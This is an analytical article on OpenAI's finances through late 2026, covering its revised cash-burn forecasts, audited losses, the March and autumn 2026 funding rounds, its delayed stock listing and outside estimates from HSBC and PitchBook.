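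Headlines about these forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different years. In September 2025, The Information reported an expected burn of $115 billion for 2025 through 2029. That figure comes from the same forecast as the $69 billion in the table, but it looks much worse because it includes 2025 and leaves out the surplus expected in 2030. The $111 billion that OpenAI added in February 2026 runs through 2030 and closely matches the $110 billion difference between the table's two totals. Adding the $111 billion to the $115 billion gives $226 billion, which is about right for 2025 through 2029 but $47 billion too high for 2026 through 2030.

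The forecasts may also measure different things. The May and July totals are for free cash flow, while The Information reports cash burn, which a company can define as it likes in its own documents.

### Why the forecasts changed

The Decoder (2025) attributes the increase in the third quarter of 2025 mainly to computing. OpenAI planned to invest nearly $100 billion in its own data centers and chips by 2030, to depend less on cloud providers and eventually pay less. It also expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than planned. The article also mentions roughly $20 billion of extra stock-based pay through 2030, which would increase OpenAI's losses much more than its burn.

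OpenAI lowered its expected surplus for 2030 from $41 billion to $38 billion, even though it had just raised its revenue forecast for that year by about 15%. Any savings the investment in data centers was supposed to bring don't show up by then.

Training and inference were again the main causes of the increase in forecast burn in February 2026. OpenAI raised its planned training spending for 2026 from $19 billion to $32 billion, an increase of $13 billion, which is more than the $8 billion it added to its expected burn for the year. Running the models had also cost more than planned. OpenAI had aimed for an adjusted gross margin of 46% in 2025 but reached 33%, a shortfall worth about $1.7 billion on that year's revenue. It also dropped its goal of a 70% margin by 2029.

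OpenAI raised its revenue forecasts as well, by about 27% for the five years, The Information reported. Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough idea of how much the company planned to spend in total. (It is only rough because customers don't always pay in the year of the sale.)

| 2026 to 2030, $ billion | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 535 | 69 | 604 |
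| February 2026 | about 680 | 179 | about 860 |
| July 2026 | 840 | 278 | 1,118 |

In less than a year, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by about $300 billion and its planned spending by more than $500 billion, or about $1.70 in added spending for every added dollar of revenue.

The largest revision came between February and May 2026, when the expected cash burn rose by about $126 billion. None of the press accounts explains the increase. The most likely cause is new contracts with cloud providers, which raised projected computing spending around that time.

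Most of the extra burn may fall late in the period. A mid-June report still listed OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 as $25 billion and $57 billion, the same as in February. If the May forecast kept those figures, the expected burn for 2028 through 2030 rose from $97 billion to $223 billion. In that case, OpenAI either no longer expected a surplus in 2030 or expected to burn more than $260 billion in 2028 and 2029 combined. But the June report may simply have repeated the older numbers.

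The burn forecast then fell by $27 billion between May and July. 鲍 takes this partly as a sign that sales were going better than expected, which is plausible because new models lifted revenue in July. Stan attributes it to partner financing. Neither cites OpenAI for the reason, and the change may be too small to need a special explanation. With revenue and spending both around $1 trillion, a 3% revision to either would be enough to cause it.

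### When OpenAI expected to stop burning cash

In early 2025, OpenAI expected positive free cash flow from 2029. By the third quarter, it had pushed the date back to 2030. Fortune reported "2029 or 2030" that November. This is consistent with the table because a company can start generating cash late in a year and still have negative cash flow for the full year. OpenAI kept the 2030 date in February 2026. Reports on its later forecasts don't give a date.

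OpenAI's forecast date for positive cash flow slipped by one year, but the amount of money it expected to burn before then grew more than fivefold. In early 2025, it expected to burn $39 billion from 2026 until cash flow turned positive. The forecast rose to $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $218 billion in February 2026.

The surplus expected in 2030 hardly changed, going from $41 billion to $38 billion to $39 billion, while the expected burn for 2028 rose almost eightfold. Expected revenue for 2030 also rose by more than $100 billion between early 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI apparently planned to spend all of the increase. The stable surplus could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may pick a year in which it wants to generate cash and fit the rest of the plan around it. In that case the surplus is more of a target than a prediction, and its stability isn't evidence that OpenAI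 will reach it.

### The December revision

In December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 80% higher than forecast in February, and the 2027 figure is 30% lower. The two-year total rose slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion.

An obvious explanation is that OpenAI brought spending forward from 2027 to 2026. If that were all, its spending in 2027 would have to be lower than in the February forecast. It seems to be considerably higher:

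| $ billion | February forecast | December forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Cash burn in 2026 | 25 | 45 | +20 |
| **Implied spending in 2026** | **55** | **80** | **+25** |
| Revenue in 2027 | 62 | 105 | +43 |
| Cash burn in 2027 | 57 | 40 | −17 |
| **Implied spending in 2027** | **119** | **145** | **+26** |

Implied spending rises by about $25 billion in each of the two years. The two-year burn stays almost the same only because OpenAI now expects $48 billion more revenue, nearly all of it in 2027. A change in timing can't explain the whole revision, though OpenAI may have moved some payments forward, either from 2028 or later, or from 2027, with new spending replacing them.

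The revised forecast for 2026 is also more certain than the one for 2027, because with only weeks of 2026 left, OpenAI should know roughly how much cash it will use. The lower burn in 2027 depends on revenue tripling. If revenue were the $62 billion OpenAI forecast in February and spending stayed at $145 billion, the burn would be $83 billion, about twice the current forecast. The actual burn would probably be somewhat lower, since costs would fall too.

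The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？全年现金消耗料达450亿美元，明年仍将烧掉400亿*, names computing, the Jalapeno chip and the planned consumer device as drivers of the spending but gives no 2026 amounts for them. It also cites The Information's suggestion that the higher burn may force OpenAI to choose between its lines of business.

### Forecasts and results for 2025

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, close to its forecasts. Early in the year it forecast about $7 billion, and in September it expected more than $8 billion, roughly $1.5 billion above the earlier projection, according to Fortune.

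The September forecast was easy to make because more than half the year was over, although most of the burn was still to come. *OpenAI’s First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first six months, which leaves about $5.5 billion of the forecast for the second half.

The losses in OpenAI's audited accounts are far larger than its cash burn. Zitron obtained the accounts in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was reluctant to judge OpenAI by leaked numbers and expected the company's stock market filing to provide final figures within months. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so the leaked accounts remain the best available.

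| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Total costs | −12.5 | −34.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.8** | **−20.9** |
| Accounting charges, interest and other items, net (calculation) | −0.1 | −39.4 |
| Losses assigned to other owners | +3.7 | +21.8 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−5.1** | **−38.5** |
| Free cash flow | about −2 | about −8 |

Journalists have used several of these numbers to describe OpenAI's losses, and have sometimes confused them. The headline of 赵 (2026), *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, describes OpenAI as burning $34 billion in 2025, but that figure is its total costs, and revenue covered 38% of them.

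#### From the operating loss to the net loss

Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its investors held *convertible interests*, rights that could later turn into shares. US accounting rules treat such rights as a liability, so OpenAI had to record a charge when they gained value. Its charge for convertible interests and warrants was $41.55 billion in 2025.

Interest and other items reduced the loss slightly, to $60.35 billion. Zitron found that OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of it to *noncontrolling interests*, the outside owners of parts of its corporate group. That left the net loss of $38.5 billion.

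This net loss was almost eight times the 2024 figure, but most of the increase reflects the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold, more slowly than revenue, which grew 3.5-fold.

People familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that they didn't expect the charge to recur after the restructuring, 赵 writes. But according to 龙, OpenAI recorded about $12.4 billion of similar charges in the first quarter of 2026, related to issuing shares to investors and setting up the OpenAI Foundation. These charges pushed its net loss for the quarter above $21.3 billion. Net losses will therefore probably be a poor guide to OpenAI's finances in 2026 too.

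#### From the operating loss to the cash burn

The operating loss is about $13 billion larger than the cash burn, even though it excludes charges for convertible interests. 赵 lists stock-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft among the costs that used no cash. A credit lets OpenAI use Microsoft's servers without paying for them at the time, but the computing still counts as a cost.

The press reports don't divide the $13 billion between these items. Stock-based pay came to a little over $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. If it never exceeded $2.3 billion in any quarter of 2025, the 2025 total was at most about $9 billion, and credits, unpaid bills and other differences must account for at least about $4 billion.

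Unpaid bills may be a large part of that. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron, although some of this debt could date from before 2025. Early payments from customers would also have reduced the burn.

Some of these savings are temporary. Once its credits run out, OpenAI has to pay cash for the same computing, and it eventually has to pay its overdue bills. The low burn in 2025 may therefore have contributed to the high burn in 2026.

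### Losses in 2026

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. No outlet has reported its burn for the second or third quarter, but figures for its losses are available.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Costs without stock-based pay (calculation) | −12.7 | −16.8 | −20.9 |
| **Adjusted operating loss** | **−7.0 (calculation)** | **−10.1** | **−10.9** |
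| Stock-based pay | −2.3 | – | −2.6 (calculation) |
| **Operating loss** | **−9.3** | – | **−13.5** |
| Free cash flow | −3.7 | – | – |

News outlets have reported two different losses for the third quarter. In November, The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Dina reported. In December, the Financial Times reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. The $2.6 billion difference is almost certainly stock-based pay. No outlet has reported stock-based pay for the third quarter separately, but the difference is close to the first quarter's $2.3 billion.

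The higher number in December therefore doesn't mean OpenAI's results had got worse since November. On the same measure, the loss grew by 8%. Comparing the second quarter's $10.1 billion with $13.5 billion would suggest it grew by a third, but those figures use different measures.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, Dina reported, on revenue that was much higher than OpenAI's by Anthropic's own count.

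The Information described spending as accelerating sharply in the second half of the year, but the costs in the table don't show this through September. They rose by about $4 billion in each of the second and third quarters. Either the acceleration came mostly in the fourth quarter, or OpenAI was paying for things it doesn't immediately record as costs, such as chips, buildings and computing it will use later.

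The annual forecast supports the second possibility. If costs rise by another $4 billion in the fourth quarter and revenue reaches $12.6 billion, the adjusted operating loss for 2026 would be about $40 billion, $5 billion less than the expected burn. In the first quarter, however, the burn was only about half as large as the adjusted loss. So from April to December, OpenAI would have to burn about $8 billion more than its adjusted losses.

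OpenAI's new data center in Georgia, advance payments to suppliers, or old bills from Microsoft could account for some of the gap. The gap is also the best evidence that OpenAI has brought some spending forward, because buildings, chips and advance payments are mostly for use in later years.

It would also be a big change from earlier years, when OpenAI's cash burn was much smaller than its operating loss:

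| | Operating loss, $ billion | Cash burn, $ billion | Burn as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.8 | about 2 | about 23% |
| 2025 | 20.9 | about 8 | about 38% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 40% |
| Full year 2026, estimate | about 50 | 45 | about 90% |

The estimate for 2026 assumes about $10 billion of stock-based pay on top of the $40 billion adjusted loss. If it is roughly right, non-cash costs would no longer make up most of OpenAI's losses that year.

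### What the forecasting record is worth

OpenAI has usually underestimated how much cash it would burn, and for 2026 it did so by a wide margin. Its forecast for that year rose from $8 billion to $17 billion, then to $25 billion, and then to $45 billion. It made the $25 billion forecast in February, after the year had begun. OpenAI also underestimated its 2026 revenue, so the error came from spending growing faster than sales rather than from general optimism about the business.

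If the July total were too low by the same proportion as the February forecast for 2026, the five-year burn would be about $500 billion. Adjusting instead for the error in the early forecast for 2025, which missed by about $1 billion, or 14%, would give about $320 billion. With only one finished year and one nearly finished, there is no good way to choose between these figures.

The expected burn rose partly because OpenAI chose to sign more computing contracts after making some of these forecasts, so not all of the revisions were corrections of mistakes. OpenAI can also scale back its plans, within the limits of its contracts. It has already lowered two projections, the five-year total in July and the 2027 burn in December, though it hasn't yet had to deliver either reduction.

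The four or five revisions also aren't independent tests, because the same company made all of them in less than two years, presumably starting each time from the previous version. Investors were eager to fund AI for most of that period, so the revisions are little guide to what OpenAI would do if money became scarce. The reported revisions are probably a skewed sample too, since newspapers are more likely to cover a forecast that rises by $100 billion than one that barely changes.

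The changes in past forecasts matter most for 2030, the year furthest from any actual results. OpenAI might burn far more than it expects by then, as it did in 2026. But if investors and lenders provided less than the plan requires, OpenAI would have to burn less than forecast, and it would have less computing power and probably less revenue.

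## Where the cash to cover the gap would come from

OpenAI has lined up about 62% of the cash it expects to burn by 2030. It held about $40 billion at the end of 2025, investors committed another $122 billion in March 2026, and about $11 billion more arrived in November. That totals $173 billion, leaving $105 billion of the projected $278 billion to find. If OpenAI still plans a $39 billion surplus in 2030, it will have to find $144 billion before then.

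### The March 2026 round

On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and much of it had not arrived yet. The $852 billion valuation includes the new money, so the investors were buying about 14% of the company.

OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion to just over $73 billion in the first quarter, according to 龙. The company burned $3.7 billion in those three months, so about $37 billion of new money must have come in. Another $85 billion was due later.

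| $ billion | Committed | Paid by end of March | Paid or due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50 | 15 | 13.7 in the second quarter, 21.3 in July |
| SoftBank | 30 | 0 | 10 each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| Nvidia | 30 | about 10 (calculation) | about 20, dates not reported |
| All others | 12 (calculation) | 12 (assumption) | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **37** | **85** |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the three largest commitments, PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports Amazon's payments, and 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports SoftBank's. The other investors include Microsoft, venture capital firms, asset managers, and individuals who put in more than $3 billion through their banks. If these other investors all paid at closing, Nvidia must have paid the remaining $10 billion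 or so.

A quarterly report by NVIDIA (2026) fits this estimate. NVIDIA's holdings in private companies grew by a net $17.9 billion in the three months to 26 April, so it is very unlikely to have paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by then. It also had $27 billion of investment commitments that it expected to pay by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027. NVIDIA doesn't say how much of that was for OpenAI, but it could have been $20 billion.

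Amazon's last $35 billion looked like the least certain part of the round. In February, Amazon said the money would follow "when certain conditions are met", and Bloomberg described it as contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. But the contract let Amazon buy the shares before OpenAI met a condition, and required it to buy them once OpenAI did, according to the company filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). The agreement would have ended if Amazon hadn't invested by the end of 2028, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

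Amazon paid in full by the end of July without giving a reason, even though OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon may just have wanted the shares at the March price, since investors were discussing a valuation about 40% higher by September. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to expand its cloud contract with Amazon by about $100 billion over eight years. Those payments would average $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover the first four years.

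SoftBank borrowed to pay its share, selling $11.1 billion of bonds in September. That was a world record for high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier, according to Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns about 13% of it. In May, it lowered its target for a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion, 每经网 reported, which suggests lenders were already wary of those shares as collateral. SoftBank may find it hard to invest this much again.

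### How long the money would last

The table starts with OpenAI's cash at the end of March and subtracts the burn it forecast in December, which was $45 billion for 2026, of which it had already burned $3.7 billion, and $40 billion for 2027. The table leaves out the November money.

| $ billion | No further installments | All installments |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of March 2026 | 73 | 73 |
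| Installments after March | 0 | 85 |
| Burn, April to December 2026 | −41 | −41 |
| **Cash at the end of 2026** | **32** | **117** |
| Burn in 2027 | −40 | −40 |
| **Cash at the end of 2027** | **−8** | **77** |

OpenAI would have run out of money around October 2027 without further installments, but Amazon and SoftBank have since paid in full. Even if Nvidia never paid its last $20 billion, OpenAI would have about $57 billion left at the end of 2027.

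With all the installments, the money would last until late 2028 or early 2029. If OpenAI burned $85 billion in 2028, as it forecast in February, the $77 billion would run out that November. If it burned $64 billion a year, the average implied by the July total, the money would last until about March 2029. The $11 billion from November adds roughly two months. Using the February forecasts for 2026 and 2027 hardly changes the result, because the combined burn for those years was almost the same.

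The Financial Times estimated that the $122 billion would be gone by 2028, according to the Milwaukee Sun. That is consistent with the calculation above if "by 2028" means during that year. OpenAI would have burned $81 billion of it by the end of 2027, and the remaining $41 billion would run out between June and August 2028. The calculation gives a later date because it also counts the cash OpenAI had before the round.

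For the money to run out before 2028, as the newspaper may have meant, OpenAI would have to burn $122 billion between April 2026 and December 2027, 50% more than it now expects. That could still happen if sales disappoint. If revenue stayed flat and OpenAI burned $95 billion in 2027, it would end the year with only about $22 billion, plus the November money.

OpenAI can't wait until its cash runs out to raise more, though. Suppliers building data centers for it would become nervous long before then, and investors could demand much better terms from a company weeks away from missing a payment. To keep half a year's burn in reserve at $64 billion a year, OpenAI would need new money by about September 2028 instead of March 2029, again without counting the November money.

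### The autumn 2026 round

In mid-September 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed a new funding round with investors at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI then raised its target valuation to $1.4 trillion or more and began seeking $30 billion that month, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a later Financial Times report based on six people familiar with the fundraising.

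By the end of October, OpenAI had cut the funding round's target to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that shares in AI companies had fallen sharply and some investors had reduced their commitments. OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. On 2 November, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion target.

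Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors wired $11 billion on 6 November and that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks. But by 1 December OpenAI still hadn't filled the round, and it gave investors more time to commit.

OpenAI doesn't face an immediate cash crisis. If Nvidia has paid its share and the burn forecast is right, OpenAI will end 2026 with about $128 billion, including the November money. The missing $9 billion would cover only about ten weeks of burn at the 2026 rate. The round matters more as a sign of how easily OpenAI could raise the other $105 billion.

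The list of expected investors is not very encouraging. Faisal names the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. All except Founders Fund appear in OpenAI's list of investors in the March round. OpenAI may therefore be relying mainly on companies that already own a lot of its shares and have a reason to support the share price.

### Why investors hesitated

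Investors objected to OpenAI's valuation and how quickly it spends cash. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. This is one adviser's experience, but it contrasts with March, when individuals invested more than $3 billion.

*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some backers were also irritated that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Critics also questioned OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments and ambiguous annualized revenue figures. The complaint about revenue is understandable, because the reported figure dropped from $70 billion to $50 billion during the fundraising.

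The $1.25 trillion valuation looks less extreme next to the March round. New investors would pay about 31 times annualized third-quarter revenue, while the March investors paid about 37 times annualized first-quarter revenue, which was $23 billion.

But OpenAI's shares look expensive next to Anthropic's. Anthropic went public in November, raising more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its market value had slipped to $1.4 trillion by early December, Dina reported. That is about 21 times its revenue by the same calculation. Anthropic's method of counting sales makes its revenue look higher, but even if 16% of all that revenue went to cloud partners, its market value would be only about 25 times what remained. Anthropic also loses far less money than OpenAI, and its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, according to Deutscher.

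An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". If OpenAI were worth 20% less than Anthropic, its valuation would be about $1.12 trillion.

Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's fundraising harder in another way. Investors who want a stake in a leading AI company can now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day, whereas OpenAI's investors may have to wait for its listing. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was also well below the $2 trillion first expected, which made it harder for OpenAI to defend a similar price, Faisal writes.

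The fall in AI shares is a more likely cause of OpenAI's cut to its target than Anthropic's listing, because OpenAI made the cut before Anthropic's shares started trading. The listing probably had more to do with OpenAI's difficulty in raising the last $9 billion.

OpenAI responded by citing its third-quarter growth. It also told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. In March it reported just over 50 million subscribers, so if the two figures count the same thing, the number of paying users has almost doubled. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't resolve investors' concern about costs.

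OpenAI could probably fill the round by lowering its share price further. Selling $20 billion of new shares would give the buyers 1.6% of the company if it was valued at $1.25 trillion before the sale, and 3.1% at half that valuation, so the extra shares would dilute existing owners only slightly. But a lower price would reduce the paper value of all existing shares, including those OpenAI uses to pay employees, and investors would expect a lower price at the listing too.

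### A stock market listing

A stock market listing is the most obvious way for OpenAI to raise the missing $105 billion. Anthropic raised about that much in a single day of share sales, which is evidence that the market can supply such a sum to an AI company.

OpenAI has been delaying its stock market listing for months. In June, it announced that it had filed confidentially to go public but might not hurry to list after regulators finished their review, according to 龙. Tangermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that Friar, the chief financial officer, told employees in August that Anthropic might list first and that this was fine because "we are running our own race". On 19 September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

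Safety may be a real reason for the delay, but it is probably not the only one. Tangermann writes that OpenAI announced over the summer, before Altman gave this explanation, that it would wait until at least 2027. Kitson attributes the delay to pressure from Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic went public two months after Altman's statement. The weak market and the trouble with the autumn round could be reasons not to bring the listing forward now, but they don't explain the original decision.

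OpenAI can wait a while to go public, because a listing in the first half of 2027 would come at least a year before its money runs out under current forecasts. Another year's delay would leave it much less time to find an alternative if the share sale went badly.

The price is uncertain as well. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves. Investors will also be able to read its audited accounts and compare its losses directly with Anthropic's. Selling $100 billion of new shares at a pre-sale valuation of $1.25 trillion would give the buyers about 7% of OpenAI, which its existing owners could easily accept. It may be harder to find buyers for that many shares in a company that expects to keep burning cash for years.

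A listing could supply the money in stages. Once public, a company can sell more shares, usually much faster than a private company can negotiate a funding round. OpenAI could raise $50 billion in 2027 and another $55 billion in 2028 or 2029, as long as investors still wanted its shares.

### Borrowing

OpenAI has no credit rating, which limits how much it can borrow. Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay, and many pension funds and insurers mostly buy bonds with good ratings. An unrated company therefore has fewer potential lenders and has to pay them more interest.

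A credit rating wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Lenders want to see cash coming in that can repay them, but OpenAI expects to burn cash for several more years. Lenders would mostly be relying on its ability to raise money from someone else later.

OpenAI's bank credit is small relative to its needs. In March, it expanded a credit line from a group of large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, to about $4.7 billion, none of which it had used by then. The full amount would cover about five weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

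SoftBank's $11.1 billion bond sale, if it was a world record for high-yield bonds, suggests how much a risky company can borrow at once. OpenAI would need more than nine sales of that size to raise $105 billion. It could spread them over several years or offer lenders collateral such as chips. But partners own most of the data centers OpenAI uses and have already borrowed heavily to build them. Many lenders therefore already depend on OpenAI's rent payments and may not want to lend to it directly as well.

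Interest would also add to the burn. At 8%, a debt of $105 billion would cost $8.4 billion a year, compared with an average burn of $64 billion from 2028 to 2030. If OpenAI had a surplus of about $39 billion in 2030, it could pay the interest and repay the debt in three or four years. If it were still burning cash in 2030, it would have to borrow more to pay the interest.

One advantage of debt over shares is that lenders don't take part of the company. OpenAI will probably use both, going public first because money from new shareholders would reassure lenders.

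### How much of the company new shares would take

If the July total still holds, OpenAI will burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. The table shows the result if OpenAI kept its existing cash as a reserve and covered all of this by selling new shares, either at the autumn round's valuation or at half of it. Both valuations are from before the sale, and the example assumes that all the shares sell at one price.

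| | Valuation of $1,250 billion | Valuation of $625 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New shares, $ billion | 193 | 193 |
| Value after the sale, $ billion | 1,443 | 818 |
| **New investors' share of the company** | **13.4%** | **23.6%** |
| SoftBank's share, now about 13% | 11.3% | 9.9% |

If OpenAI used its existing cash too and sold only $105 billion of shares, the new investors would get 7.7% or 14.4%.

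Even at the lower valuation, the existing owners would keep more than three quarters of the company, so OpenAI could fund the whole plan by selling shares without costing them control, if it found enough buyers. Finding them would be much harder than accepting the dilution, because $193 billion is almost twice what Anthropic raised in its record listing, and OpenAI is still struggling to raise $20 billion.

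OpenAI's valuation would probably halve only if its sales disappointed or investors lost faith in AI generally. If sales were weaker, OpenAI would burn more than $193 billion unless it cut its spending, so it would have to sell even more shares at the lower price.

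## Outside estimates and what would make the plan fail or succeed

In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would burn about $282 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI's own forecast at the time implied a net burn of $69 billion for 2026 through 2030. The July 2026 presentation raised the projected burn to $278 billion, almost the same as HSBC's estimate.

### HSBC's model

HSBC expected OpenAI to have 3 billion users by 2030, up from about 800 million, and 10% of them to pay, up from about 5%. It also estimated the size of the consumer and business markets and OpenAI's share of each. Those estimates imply about $72 billion from consumers and $143 billion from businesses in 2030, close to the $213 billion total that Lichtenberg reports in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (2025). The bank put computing costs at $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030.

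| HSBC's estimate through 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash burn | −282 |
| Nvidia's investment and sales of AMD shares | +26 |
| Unused debt and equity facilities | +24 |
| Cash available in mid-2025 | +17.5 |
| **Gap according to these figures (calculation)** | **−214.5** |
| **Gap that HSBC reported** | **−207** |

Techzine, a technology news site, describes the $282 billion as money OpenAI would have left after paying all its costs. That can't be right, because putting that much towards a $792 billion computing bill would still leave a gap of over $440 billion. Treating the $282 billion as cash burned gives a figure within $8 billion of HSBC's gap, and Lichtenberg also says that cumulative free cash flow would be negative.

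In one of HSBC's scenarios, 20% of users pay instead of 10%, which brings OpenAI another $194 billion in revenue, nearly enough to close the gap. But OpenAI would also spend more to serve the new subscribers. At its gross margin of 39% in early 2026, the added revenue would reduce the burn by only about $76 billion, or somewhat more if those subscribers already used the free version heavily.

More users would help much less. Each extra 500 million would add about $36 billion of revenue, so closing the gap this way would take almost 3 billion more users than HSBC already expected, bringing OpenAI's total to about the number of people who use the internet. The bank also considered a larger share of digital advertising and cheaper computing. It thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had already worried lenders by taking on so much debt for data centers.

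### What 2026 has changed

OpenAI is ahead of HSBC's assumption about paying users. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts the number of paying users at more than 100 million, or about 8% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported this autumn, and HSBC didn't expect that share to reach 10% until 2030. The bank also expected all AI companies combined to earn about $24 billion from consumer advertising in 2030, while OpenAI now forecasts $100 billion for itself.

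In the business market, OpenAI has done worse than HSBC assumed. HSBC expected its share to fall from about 50% to 37% by 2030. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note for the data company PitchBook, puts it at 27% in the first quarter of 2026, behind Anthropic's 40%. The two sources may define the market differently. OpenAI's business sales have also doubled since then, so its share has probably recovered somewhat.

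A change to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may matter more than any of these. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but in April 2026 the companies capped the total at $38 billion through 2030. Rolfes estimates that the cap saves OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. The saving would be larger under the July forecast. If the 20% applied to all $840 billion of forecast revenue, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $168 billion without the cap, and its projected burn would be roughly $408 billion instead of $278 billion.

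OpenAI has also raised $133 billion since HSBC published its estimate, including money that investors had committed but not yet paid. HSBC had already counted up to $26 billion of that, from Nvidia. The new money would reduce the $207 billion gap to between $74 billion and $100 billion, less than the $105 billion OpenAI still has to find under its July forecast.

OpenAI and HSBC forecast similar cash burn but disagree widely about revenue. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 is 64% higher than HSBC's, while its forecast for computing costs is only 8% higher. OpenAI probably expects to spend far more than HSBC assumed on everything other than computing. If OpenAI is right about its costs and HSBC is right about revenue, the burn will be much larger than either of them forecast.

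### Newer estimates

Rolfes calculated in June 2026 that OpenAI needed a gross margin of 54% to break even on revenue of $30 billion, or 42% on revenue of $100 billion. With a gross margin below 37%, revenue growth would increase the cash burn.

His results fit a formula in which free cash flow equals revenue multiplied by the difference between the gross margin and 37%, minus $5 billion of fixed costs. The 37% matches the sum of his estimates for research (20% of revenue), sales and administration (12%) and Microsoft's share (5%). For example, with $100 billion of revenue and a 65% gross margin, free cash flow would be $28 billion minus $5 billion, or $23 billion.

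The weak point is research spending, which was $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, far more than 20% of revenue plus a small fixed amount. If research stayed at that level, about $34 billion a year, and other costs took 17% of revenue, OpenAI would need a 51% margin to break even on $100 billion of revenue and couldn't break even on $30 billion at any margin. Some research spending is stock-based pay, which uses no cash, but not enough to justify the lower estimates. Rolfes also mistakes the $665 billion spending forecast for cash burn.

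His list of what would improve his opinion of OpenAI is more useful. He would drop his negative rating if the company's stock market filing showed any two of four things:

| Condition | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Gross margin above 40% in the second or third quarter of 2026 | 39% in the first quarter, nothing reported since |
| Existing business customers spending over 30% more than a year earlier | No reported figure |
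| More than half of revenue from business products and the API | About half or slightly more |
| Infrastructure commitments below $400 billion, with clear ways out | About $730 billion in signed cloud contracts |

OpenAI has probably met one of these and is close on another, but its commitments are still far above $400 billion.

In *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (July 2026), Rolfes estimates that OpenAI's free cash flow will be about −$110 billion in 2028 and that the company will break even around 2030. He starts from a projected burn of $85 billion for 2028 and adds capital spending and investment. If the $85 billion already includes some of that spending, he has counted it twice. His 2028 figure still fits within the July total of $278 billion. OpenAI now expects to burn another $85 billion across 2026 and 2027, which would leave $83 billion for 2029 and 2030.

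In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) looked at a single generation of models. They estimated that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, compared with $5 billion of research spending in the four months before GPT-5's release. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about ten months of sales to recover the research spending, but Google released an arguably better model within three months.

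Sevilla and colleagues still think AI companies could become profitable, because sales are growing fast and what researchers learn from one model helps with the next. But their estimate shows why it is hard for OpenAI to recover its costs even when it makes a profit on each answer.

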